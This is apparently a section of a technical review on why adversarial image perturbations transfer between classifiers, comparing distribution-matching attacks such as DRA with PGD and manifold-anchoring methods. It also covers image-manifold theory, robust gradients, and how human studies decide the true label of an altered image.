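The gradient penalty in DRA's matching loss is almost the same as the one Zhang, Hu and colleagues use, but theirs isn't squared. In a ReLU network, however, the trace can outweigh DRA's penalty on most training images. We therefore can't determine from the formula alone whether the retrained surrogate is smoother, and Zhu and colleagues don't report measuring its smoothness.

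The two explanations lead to many of the same predictions. Ordinary networks may have steep ripples in their gradients, like those in Sahu and colleagues' proof, that differ from network to network. If so, a gradient penalty should remove the ripples and leave what the networks share. Perturbations from different surrogates would then correlate more, and a negative λ would hurt transfer. Both results also fit score matching.

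The fall in accuracy to 61.06% fits score matching somewhat better, because a gradient that follows the score conflicts with correct label probabilities. The lower bound in *TRS* subtracts the error rates of both models, so a less accurate surrogate should weaken the guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the accuracy of their penalised surrogates above 90%, so a large gain in transfer does not require a large loss of accuracy. But too strong a penalty of any kind can lower accuracy, so the fall does not show which explanation is right.

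The Score Matching-Based Attack is also evidence against the distribution-based explanation. Its loss can have the opposite effect on a ReLU network's gradients, yet the attack reportedly transfers well too.

### How reliable the comparisons are

Success rates also depend on which victim models the tests include. Yu and colleagues compared 12 attacks on 18 victims of four kinds and found that the ranking of attacks changes with the victim. One of these attacks blurs the gradient to make the perturbation less sensitive to position. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-16 less often than PGD did (31.16% against 40.86%). But it was about three times as successful as PGD (23.68% against 7.65%) on a network that first views the whole image at low resolution and then examines selected patches. Yu and colleagues conclude that tests restricted to convolutional networks overestimate transfer.

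DRA was not among the 12 attacks. Its own untargeted test included only one transformer, which it fooled less often than any other victim, and its targeted tests included none. Yu and colleagues' strictest protocol counts an adversarial example as a success only if it fools every victim. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of DRA's examples did so, but their success rates for individual victims give upper and lower bounds. In the ResNet-50 test, between 29.5% and 58.46% of DRA's examples must have fooled all nine victims, compared with at most 3.82% of PGD's. DRA would therefore still outperform PGD under the stricter rule, although its success rate would be much lower.

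DRA's advantage is also large enough that small errors are unimportant. In two of Zhu and colleagues' tables, PGD's success rates from the same DenseNet-121 surrogate differ by up to 9 percentage points, although the stated standard deviations are below 1. DRA's gains on the same victim models are several times larger than that difference.

A success rate also depends on both the quality of the attack and the weakness of the victim model. Gu and colleagues describe a measure that separates the two better. It divides the change in the victim's output caused by a perturbation computed using the surrogate by the change caused by one computed using the victim itself. A value near 1 means the attacker lost little by not having access to the victim.

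Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark confirms that DRA transfers well but doesn't show why. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proposes DRAP, a different attack despite the similar name. The paper also says that comparing attacks like these is difficult in practice, because attacks that retrain a surrogate depend on settings chosen for one architecture, and repeating the training for five surrogates takes a lot of computation.

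### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment is to retrain the same network twice, once with DRA's full matching loss and once with only the squared length of the gradient. When the squared distance is expanded, the score affects training only through the term that becomes the trace, so the loss without the trace is an ordinary gradient penalty and contains no information about where images of a class lie. Both networks should use a smooth activation such as SoftPlus, so that the trace is computed correctly, and the strength of each loss should be adjusted until the networks are equally smooth and accurate. Attacks made on the network trained without the trace should transfer much worse if DRA works because it follows the distribution, and about as well if it works because of smoothness.

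An experiment with a slightly robust surrogate could test the same point without retraining. By Bayes' rule, adding the gradient of log p(x) to the classifier gradient gives the class-conditional score. A diffusion model can estimate the added term fairly well near a photograph, because it was trained on many similar images. An attacker could run the attack with and without this term, keeping the surrogate, number of steps and cap of 16/255 the same. If the density matters, the term should improve transfer. A control run could add the same term computed for an unrelated photograph, to check that any improvement does not come merely from a different or smoother direction.

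## Where misclassified images lie relative to the image manifold

The density p(x) is high where real photographs are common. Many researchers model these high-density regions as a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, called the image manifold, and assume that all natural images lie near it. They disagree about whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. This matters for distribution-matching attacks because an image off the manifold is not among the real images of any class.

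Photographs of a cup on a turning turntable form a curve in pixel space, because a single number, the angle of the table, determines all the thousands of pixel values that change. If the camera also moves up and down, the photographs form a two-dimensional surface. A tangent direction is a small change that follows the surface, such as turning the cup by one degree. An off-manifold direction leads away from the surface at a right angle, as adding television static does.

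Nearly every random change to an image moves it off the manifold. If the manifold had 20 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, on average only 0.7% (20/3,072) of a random perturbation's squared length would be in directions tangent to the manifold.

An attack can make a classifier mislabel a picture of a frog in two ways. It can move the picture off the image manifold by adding a pattern that no camera would record, or it can move the picture along the manifold, through natural pictures of the frog in other poses and lighting, until it reaches one that the classifier gets wrong. If the attack moves the picture far enough along the manifold, the picture no longer shows a frog, and the new label may be correct.

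### What training leaves open

Training measures the loss only at training images. Suppose that these lie exactly on a flat manifold, and describe every image by its position u along the manifold and its displacement v away from it, so that v is zero for natural images. Let one two-class network have log-odds h(u), and let another have

$$h(u) + c \cdot v.$$

The two networks agree on every natural image for any value of c, so they have the same training loss and test accuracy. But if c is large, moving an image a tiny distance off the manifold changes the label the second network gives it.

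In a linear model, training cannot adjust c, because the gradient of the loss with respect to c is proportional to v, which is zero at every training image. So c keeps its random starting value unless weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks it. Two models with different starting values would then have unrelated weaknesses off the manifold, and an attack that exploits one model's weaknesses would not transfer to the other. Training constrains real networks a little off the manifold, because they are not linear and real photographs contain camera noise.

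Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that even with perfect knowledge of the data, the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold. Every class density is zero there, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The paper defines the classifier there by adding noise to the data, which spreads the density over all of pixel space.

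### How the score points back

Adding noise also gives the score a simple form. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the density around a flat manifold is a density along the manifold, $q_\sigma(u|y)$, times a Gaussian in v. The score therefore has two parts at right angles to each other:

$$s_y(x) = \Big(\nabla_u \log q_\sigma(u|y),\;\; -\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

*Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) derives this split and describes the second part as a contraction toward the subspace that contains the data. At a clean image, v is zero, so the score points along the manifold. After a small displacement, the second part dominates. With σ = 0.01, moving two colour levels in one off-manifold coordinate produces a component of −78 in that coordinate, and there may be thousands of such coordinates.

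The result extends to curved manifolds. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that, at any point close enough to the manifold, the direction of the score approaches the direction to the nearest point on the manifold as the noise shrinks. They use this to estimate the manifold's dimension by adding slight noise to one data point many times, collecting the scores that a diffusion model gives, and counting the directions in which those scores have almost no component. For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, the estimates were 11 and 51. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, the estimate was 1, while a linear method gave 98. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold, but the estimate stayed reliable for data concentrated closely around a sphere.

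Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, identify the same directions by how fast the score changes along them. In the formula above, a step off the manifold changes the score by 1/σ² times the step's length, while a step along it usually changes the score far less. They also warn against treating high density as a sign that an image is on the manifold, because images in the densest regions are often over-smoothed, like the cartoons that Karczewski and colleagues found. An attack that increases the density far enough could therefore produce an image smoother than any photograph.

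If all classes share one manifold, the second part of the score, −v/σ², is the same for every class. This pull back toward the manifold then cancels in the classifier gradient, so the ideal classifier's gradient points only along the manifold. *TCFG* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that the pull is shared. They collected 17,000 scores at every noise level from Stable Diffusion, with and without a text prompt. The strongest directions in the two sets were similar, and the weaker ones less so. However, these are scores of latents from across the distribution, not of pixels around one image.

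This is a problem for a targeted attack because signed steps soon push the image off the manifold, and the exact score at low noise then points mostly back toward it. The information that distinguishes corn from a tree frog is in the score's weaker remaining component. Stanczuk and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because it covers only points near the manifold in question, and a photograph of a frog may not be near the part that contains corn.

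### Adversarial examples off the manifold and on it

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested directly whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and found that they do. *PixelDefend* (2017) reports that adversarial examples mostly have lower likelihoods than clean images under the generative model its defence uses. Likelihood is a weaker test, for the reason Saito and Matsubara give. Checking whether purification restores the correct label is no better, because it did so almost as often for ScoreAG's natural-looking images as for PGD's.

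Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They searched by changing the input of a generator instead of the pixels, so every candidate was an image that the generator could produce. For real data, they approximated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, a generator that maps a short list of numbers to an image. Networks that were more robust to these examples also tended to be more accurate on new images, and training on the examples improved that accuracy. This makes sense because such an example is a natural image that the network gets wrong, much like an ordinary test error. There are no test images off the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues found no necessary conflict between accuracy and robustness to ordinary attacks.

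Gilmer and others (2018) used artificial data so that they did not have to approximate the manifold. Their two classes are concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, so every point at a sphere's radius from the centre belongs to that sphere's class. Networks that rarely misclassified random points still misclassified some points on the sphere itself, close to typical points.

On a high-dimensional sphere, even rare errors must lie close to typical points. If a classifier errs on one point in 1,000 on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. A random point's first coordinate has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{500}$, so a cap centered on the first axis that holds one point in 1,000 begins at about $3.1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.14. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero and is therefore only about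 0.14 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. To double the distance to the nearest error, the error rate would have to fall below one in a billion. Xiong and colleagues use the term "concentration" for the property behind this, which is how fast a region, such as the set of errors, grows when every point in it may move a little.

The effect depends on the dimension of the manifold. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, the same error rate would leave a typical point about 0.7 from the nearest error, half the distance between two random points. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class form a manifold of about 20 dimensions. If that is right, concentration on the manifold cannot explain why a change of a few colour levels is enough to cause an error.

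Adversarial examples exist both on and off the image manifold, and an attack that may move in any direction mostly finds those off it. Salvatore and colleagues take the on-manifold examples as proof that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Leaving the manifold could still be most of the explanation.

### Dimples and brittle features

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) propose that training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. First, the boundary starts in a random orientation and quickly moves very close to the image manifold. Then it slowly forms shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side.

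In the earlier notation, this idea needs only one off-manifold coordinate, v. Let the log-odds for class B be b(u) + cv, where b is +1 on images of B and −1 on images of A. The boundary passes at v = 1/c above the images of A and at v = −1/c below those of B. If c is large, the boundary runs close to every image, and the shortest path across it leads straight off the manifold. Shamir and Melamed use this to explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and look like random noise instead of the target class. They report experiments on synthetic and natural data that support the model.

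Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed earlier that the decision boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. The best classifier in the two-Gaussian example has such a boundary. Its boundary tilts because the low-variance coordinate carries real information about the class, not because of an accident of training.

Ilyas and others (2019) argue that the same holds for photographs. They distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, which predict the class well but can flip under a small perturbation. The second Gaussian coordinate is a non-robust feature. On its own it identifies the class 84% of the time, yet a shift of 0.2 turns a typical A into a typical B.

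Ilyas and others made targeted adversarial examples and labelled each one with its target class, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone, and it classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The new network could not have learned anything about real photographs from the perturbations if they were meaningless artefacts of the first network.

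This is hard to explain with dimples alone. Dimples also don't explain transfer, because if the boundary ends up near the manifold in an arbitrary direction, that direction should differ between networks. Brittle features explain transfer easily, since networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same features, but they may not explain every perturbation. PGD's targeted examples almost always fool the surrogate but rarely fool another network, so much of the perturbation must be specific to the surrogate.

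Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the whole set of images they assign to a class becomes lower-dimensional. This objection is weak, since ignoring thousands of brittle patterns may itself cause a network to need a more specific image before it becomes confident.

### Why robust classifiers have recognisable gradients

An ordinary network's loss gradient usually looks like noise when displayed as a picture, but an adversarially trained network's gradient often shows the outlines of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Following them for many steps can produce a crude image of a chosen class, although the network was trained only to classify.

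Srinivas and colleagues explain this with off-manifold robustness, meaning that a network's output changes less when an image moves off the manifold than when it moves along it. For small changes, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the manifold. Adding a noise vector n changes an output f by about $\nabla f \cdot n$. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, and keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f\|^2$. The ratio of the two is

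$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

They also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies along the manifold, and more narrowly along what they call the signal manifold, the part of the image that carries information about the class. In a picture of a cat or a dog with an unrelated background, the gradient is zero on the background. The proof requires noised data, and the amount of noise strongly affects the gradient's direction. For the best classifier in the two-Gaussian example, 96% of the gradient's squared length lies in the thin coordinate. After adding noise of standard deviation 0.5 to both classes, only 5% does, because the noise obscures the small difference between the classes but hardly affects the large one.

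Adversarial training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the training loss preserves sensitivity along the manifold. A network has to respond to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so its output can be flattened off the manifold, but not along it, without reducing accuracy. In the network with log-odds h(u) + c · v, a gradient penalty is the only part of the training loss that depends on c, and it is smallest when c is zero. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

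Their experiments support the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They found the directions tangent to the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As the training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

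Srinivas and colleagues then compared the gradients with the class-conditional score from a diffusion model, an independent estimate that Zhu and colleagues did not have for DRA. The similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level, then declined in the networks that had become inaccurate. Transfer from slightly robust surrogates rises and falls in the same way.

Srinivas and colleagues made this comparison with LPIPS, which passes two images through a neural network and compares its responses. Two gradients can look alike by this measure and still be far from parallel. The researchers also evaluated the score at a noise level of 0.5, where little fine detail survives, whereas an attack capped at 16 levels makes much finer changes.

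Still, the result means that PGD on a moderately robust network already behaves somewhat like a distribution-matching attack. The gradient it follows points mostly along the manifold and resembles the score of the target class, without any score matching. It lacks only a component that pulls the image back to the manifold.

This also weakens one piece of evidence for DRA, the recognisable features in its perturbations of a grey image. DRA's matching loss includes a gradient penalty, and Srinivas and colleagues obtained perceptually aligned gradients using several methods, including gradient penalties. So the same features might have appeared without the term that refers to the data distribution.

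### How much of pixel space a network assigns to one class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all images with p(c|x) above 0.9, whether or not they look like that class. To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of log p(c|x), clipping the pixels to the valid range, until the probability passes 0.9. This is a targeted loss-maximising attack with no perturbation budget.

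They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If all D variances are equal, the ratio is D. Each class in the two-Gaussian example has variances of 1 and 0.01, which gives a ratio of 1.02, so by this measure the class is practically a line. The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This method needs enormously many samples in high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

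For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave similar results at full image size, even when the "class" was a string of random letters.

The samples looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's region for any class fills so much of pixel space that every image is close to it. If so, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear negative correlation between the dimension of the regions and robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under a set of strong attacks at 8/255.

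| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 289 for horse, 307 for dog | Both recognisable |
| 71.07% | 80 for deer, 133 for dog, 140 for horse | All three recognisable |

The last two rows list only the classes with recognisable samples. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250 over all ten classes. Their samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images hardly better than chance.

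These participation ratios measure how widely the samples spread, which depends on where they start, rather than the dimension of the region. The region of images with a probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is, because the network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so any small enough change to such an image keeps its probability above 0.9. In a linear two-class model, gradient ascent moves every noise image along the same direction. The spread in the other 3,071 directions does not change, so the ratio stays above 3,070 for robust and fragile models alike, as long as few pixels hit the ends of their range. A low ratio must therefore mean that the network's gradients lead many different noise images toward similar pictures. Robust networks have this property, but it does not establish that the size of the region causes adversarial examples.

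The theoretical argument also has a gap. Salvatore and colleagues model the region as an ellipsoid and calculate its distance from a random image. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. An attack at 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or 3.0, so it cannot reach even the nearest ellipsoid in the model. Real networks fit the claim better, since the measured distance from noise falls toward zero as the ratio rises, and distances from natural images are slightly shorter.

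Transfer depends on whether the regions of different networks overlap, which the paper does not measure. A huge region for "corn" explains why targeted PGD nearly always succeeds on the surrogate, but not why another network rarely assigns the resulting images to the target class.

### Suppressing off-manifold changes during an attack

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attribute poor transfer to attacks drifting off the manifold. They argue that the decision boundaries of different networks partly coincide near the manifold and diverge farther from it. Their remedy, manifold anchoring, processes the altered image before passing it to the surrogate. Ideally, an optimiser would look for an image within the budget that is close to the altered one and scores well on some measure of being natural.

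The default is to shrink the image to 90% of its size and enlarge it again. This weakens patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next and leaves broad ones almost unchanged. Another version reduces the bit depth by rounding colour values to fewer levels. With 16 levels, for example, a value of 102 that the attack raises to 110 is rounded back to 102, so the change doesn't reach the surrogate.

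Neither operation uses the location of the manifold. Fine patterns can be natural, as in fur and grass, and a faint smear of colour across the whole image could be off-manifold and still survive resizing. The attack also processes the image only to compute the loss. The final adversarial example is the unprocessed image, and signed steps have changed its pixels as much as in any other attack.

The second part of the full method is unrelated to the manifold. Before the main attack, it runs three rounds of optimisation to find a good starting perturbation, using three variants of the surrogate made by fine-tuning it and adding random noise to its weights. Liu, Guo and Gao tested the parts separately, using untargeted PGD on ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 steps and a perturbation cap of 0.03, or about 7.7 levels.

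| Attack | Six convolutional networks | Three adversarially trained networks | Three transformers | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.22% | 8.48% | 8.01% | 15.24% |
| With resizing | 29.24% | 12.67% | 9.67% | 20.21% |
| With the learned start | 30.82% | 10.11% | 8.40% | 20.04% |
| With both | 43.42% | 15.46% | 12.06% | 28.59% |

Resizing alone adds about 5 percentage points. Combining the two parts adds more than the sum of their separate gains, but the improvement on the transformers is very small.

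Replacing resizing with other operations tests the manifold explanation better, since some of them should come closer to the manifold than others. All rates below include the learned start.

| Processing | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 20.04% |
| DnCNN, a network trained to remove noise | 21.28% |
| OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.40% |
| Removing high frequencies | 25.94% |
| Reducing bit depth | 28.56% |
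| Resizing | 28.59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.74% |
| Tiny-SD, a small version of Stable Diffusion | 33.06% |

The two best results come from diffusion models, as the explanation predicts. But DnCNN, which was trained on real images to identify noise, adds only about one point, while crude resizing adds more than eight. One of the three diffusion models also does worse than resizing.

Most of the table can be explained more simply if the processing, like L2T's transformations, keeps the perturbation from relying on details that only the surrogate responds to. The results against defences are consistent with this. The full method raised PGD's success rate from 11.60% to 21.38% against JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail. The paper's other evidence is loss surfaces and how far the attack shifts the features of the surrogate and victim, and neither shows how far an image is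 from the manifold.

### What distribution-matching attacks add

Liu, Guo and Gao say that attacks transfer better when they stay near the manifold, while Zhu and colleagues say that untargeted attacks transfer better when they leave the data distribution. Both groups improved on PGD, so at least one of these explanations must be incomplete.

On the flat manifold, an untargeted distribution-matching attack moves against the score, so each unsigned step of size α multiplies the image's displacement v from the manifold by 1 + α/σ². An exact version of the attack would therefore move the image straight off the manifold, which according to Liu, Guo and Gao ruins transfer.

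The conflict eases if transfer depends on something other than whether an image leaves the manifold. With 20 tangent directions out of 3,072, the other 3,052 lead off the manifold, so two off-manifold images may have nothing else in common. PGD leaves in a direction that depends heavily on the surrogate. DRA's perturbations correlate more from one surrogate to another, so they evidently leave in directions that matter to many networks. Resizing and DRA's retraining may both work by removing the parts of a perturbation that are specific to the surrogate, which would help whether the rest pointed along the manifold or away from it. Distribution-matching attacks contribute to the debate mainly by making it unlikely that distance from the manifold alone determines whether an adversarial example transfers.

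Researchers cannot show where misclassified images lie relative to the true manifold of photographs, because nobody has observed it. Every study uses a model in its place. Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, Srinivas and colleagues used an autoencoder, and the diffusion attacks use a learned score. If the autoencoder cannot reproduce an unusual but genuine photograph, that photograph counts as off-manifold. The estimated number of dimensions also depends on the method. Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 20 for a class of small images, while Saito and Matsubara cite estimates of a few hundred for images in a diffusion model's latent space.

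Artificial data avoid this problem, and for the concentric spheres we can work out what a distribution-matching attack would do. Points are spread evenly over each sphere, so by symmetry the score of either class is directed straight toward or away from the centre, never along the sphere. A targeted attack from the inner sphere would therefore move the point outward until it reached the outer sphere, where it would truly belong to the target class. The attack would not find any of the misclassified points on the inner sphere.

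## When an image moved toward another class still counts as misclassified

Like the attack on the concentric spheres, any attack that moves an image toward real images of the target class may end where the target label is correct. If a photograph of a tree frog turned into a photograph of corn, a classifier would be right to label it "corn". The attack causes an error only if the classifier changes its answer before the true class changes and the attack stops between those two changes.

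In the two-Gaussian example, let the true class of a point be the one that is more probable given the two densities. On the path that follows B's score from A's mean, the true class changes from A to B at $x_1 = -0.5$. Three classifiers from the earlier examples change their predictions at different points on this path.

| Log-odds for B | Accuracy | Switches to B at | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
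| $4x_1 + 20x_2$ | 98.7% | $x_1 = -0.5$ | Nowhere |
| Depend only on $x_1$ | 97.7% | $x_1 = 0$ | From −0.5 to 0, where it still answers A |
| $4x_1 + 60x_2$ | 97.4% | $x_1 = -1.5$ | From −1.5 to −0.5, where it already answers B |

Under the usual count, every answer of B is a success because the image started as an A. If the attack ended at $x_1 = 0.1$, it would score three successes even though all three classifiers were correct. At −0.25, it would score one failure, against the only classifier that was wrong.

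### From tree frog to corn

Nobody knows the densities for photographs, so researchers need another rule for deciding an image's true class. The pictures that illustrate DRA cover the range of cases this rule must handle.

Zhu and colleagues show a hamster and an arctic fox that Google Cloud Vision labels as corn after a perturbation within the usual limit of 16/255, which they call imperceptible to humans. The clearest case is a tree frog with an equally faint corn texture. People still see a frog, so "corn" is an error.

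In their best-known picture, the perturbation to a tree frog is limited to 32/255, and they write that the attack can "semantically change" the frog to corn. If the result looks like a frog whose skin resembles corn kernels, someone asked to name it in one word would probably say "frog", but someone asked whether it contains anything like corn might say yes. "Corn" would then be a wrong answer from a classifier that must give a single label, but it would be harder to fault as one of several labels returned by a service.

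The third kind of picture starts from plain grey, with every value at 0.5 and no limit on the change. Every possible image is within 128 levels of that grey. Grey has no class to preserve. If the result looks like corn, the classifier is right to call it corn, and if it looks like nothing in particular, no class label is right. Neither result is an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Images of this kind can still be recognisable. In an experiment described in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people classified images synthesised to suit a network's responses. They did better when the network had received robust training rather than ordinary training. However, a network's classification of an image that started from grey provides little evidence of whether an attack works.

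The problem is milder for untargeted attacks. A frog can look unlike every frog in ImageNet and still be a frog, so moving an image out of its class's distribution does not by itself change its true class. But the image may stop showing anything recognisable. If every label other than "frog" counts as a success, the attack can succeed on an image that has no correct label.

### A pixel budget and the label of the source image

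Most studies let the altered image inherit the label of the photograph it came from and use a pixel budget to make this plausible. The rule is cheap and gives every research group the same answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state exactly what it assumes. They imagine an oracle O that gives every image its true label, or a "garbage" label if it has none, and define the size of the smallest change that alters the class:

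$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a different class}\}$$

The inherited label stays correct for every change within ε only if ε is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. That threshold differs from image to image, and finding it requires the oracle.

Straight-line distance is a particularly poor way to limit changes to an image. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change of length 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change of length 22. Random noise of the same lengths is hardly visible. A cap of 16/255 on each value allows a total length of about 24 but would still forbid both replacements, because they change some values by far more than 16 levels.

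But a per-value cap does not guarantee that an image keeps its true class either. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and others (2018) in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Sharif and others (2018) reliably fooled human labellers at 25/255, and Tsipras and others (2019) used a network robust to very small perturbations to blend one class into another at 32/255. Slightly robust networks also make good surrogates, so the networks most useful to an attack may also be the most likely to change the true class.

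A better measure of distance would help only if it already captured which images belong to the same class. Suppose it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify any image perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task.

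### When the true class changes and the answer does not

If the budget exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can be wrong because its label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when a bounded change alters its true class but not the model's label. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ makes this mistake between −0.5 and 0 in the table above. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and an overly invariant model still labels it a 3.

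The researchers made such images from MNIST digits, where comparing pixels is meaningful. For each digit, a program looked for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

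| Cap on each grey value (0 to 1) | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Robust training made the models worse on the images whose class had changed. At a cap of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of them, and a network with adversarial training at the same cap gave it to none. Another model was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change within 0.4. On the 100 images the program altered within that cap, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still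 applies after the change.

These models score well on ordinary tests because the data set contains no digits like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations but has little to do with being an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the models closer to human judgement, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

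The caps of 0.3 and 0.4 correspond to 76 and 102 levels out of 255, so the MNIST rates cannot carry over to photographs capped at 16/255. The errors still matter for distribution-matching attacks. If an attack turned an image of a frog into a convincing image of corn and a robust victim model still classified it as "frog", the standard count would include this as a successful defense.

### The class requested from a generator

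When a diffusion model creates an image from noise, the requested class usually serves as the true label. This label is only as reliable as the generator. To check the labels for ScoreAG, Kollovieh and colleagues asked 60 people recruited online to label 200 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of each kind. Participants could answer "Other / I don't know", and they saw the adversarial images before the unaltered ones. The answer most people chose counted as the human label.

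| Images | Classifier agrees with the intended class | People agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | 98% | 100% |
| Real, altered by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated with an attack | 0% | 70% |

The altered photographs kept their class in 47 of 50 cases, although the average change had a length of 0.68, above the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. Such a limit can exclude valid adversarial examples as well as admit invalid ones.

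For the images generated from noise, the 70% means that 15 of the 50 supposed errors are doubtful, because most people either saw another class or could not name one. The attack may not have caused all of these. Kollovieh and colleagues kept only generated images that the classifier mislabelled, which makes the generator's own mistakes more common in the sample. Suppose 6 of 100 generated images don't show the requested class, as in the row without an attack, and the classifier gives a label other than the requested class to those 6 and to 14 good images. Then 6 of the 20 selected images, or 30%, would not show the requested class, even if the attack had not changed what people saw.

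Zhang and colleagues define the true label by a set of pictures of one object. They acknowledge that a concept is subjective and let the user decide whether it means one particular corgi or corgis in general. A picture of a different corgi would still belong to the class but would no longer show the same dog. Keeping the true label can also conflict with transferring to other classifiers, because the images that transferred worst were those selected by the rule meant to filter out images that had strayed from the concept.

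### What people see

If people decide an image's correct class, the result depends on how long they look and which answers they may give. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation was 32 levels, large enough to notice on the screen. Thirty-eight people then sorted pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut visual processing short.

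Any noise could make a briefly shown picture harder to interpret, so some control pictures had the same perturbation flipped upside down. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the two kinds of control.

| Classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
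| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed toward "dog", with a limit of 40 levels, and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, people chose the target class more often than chance. Loss of image quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

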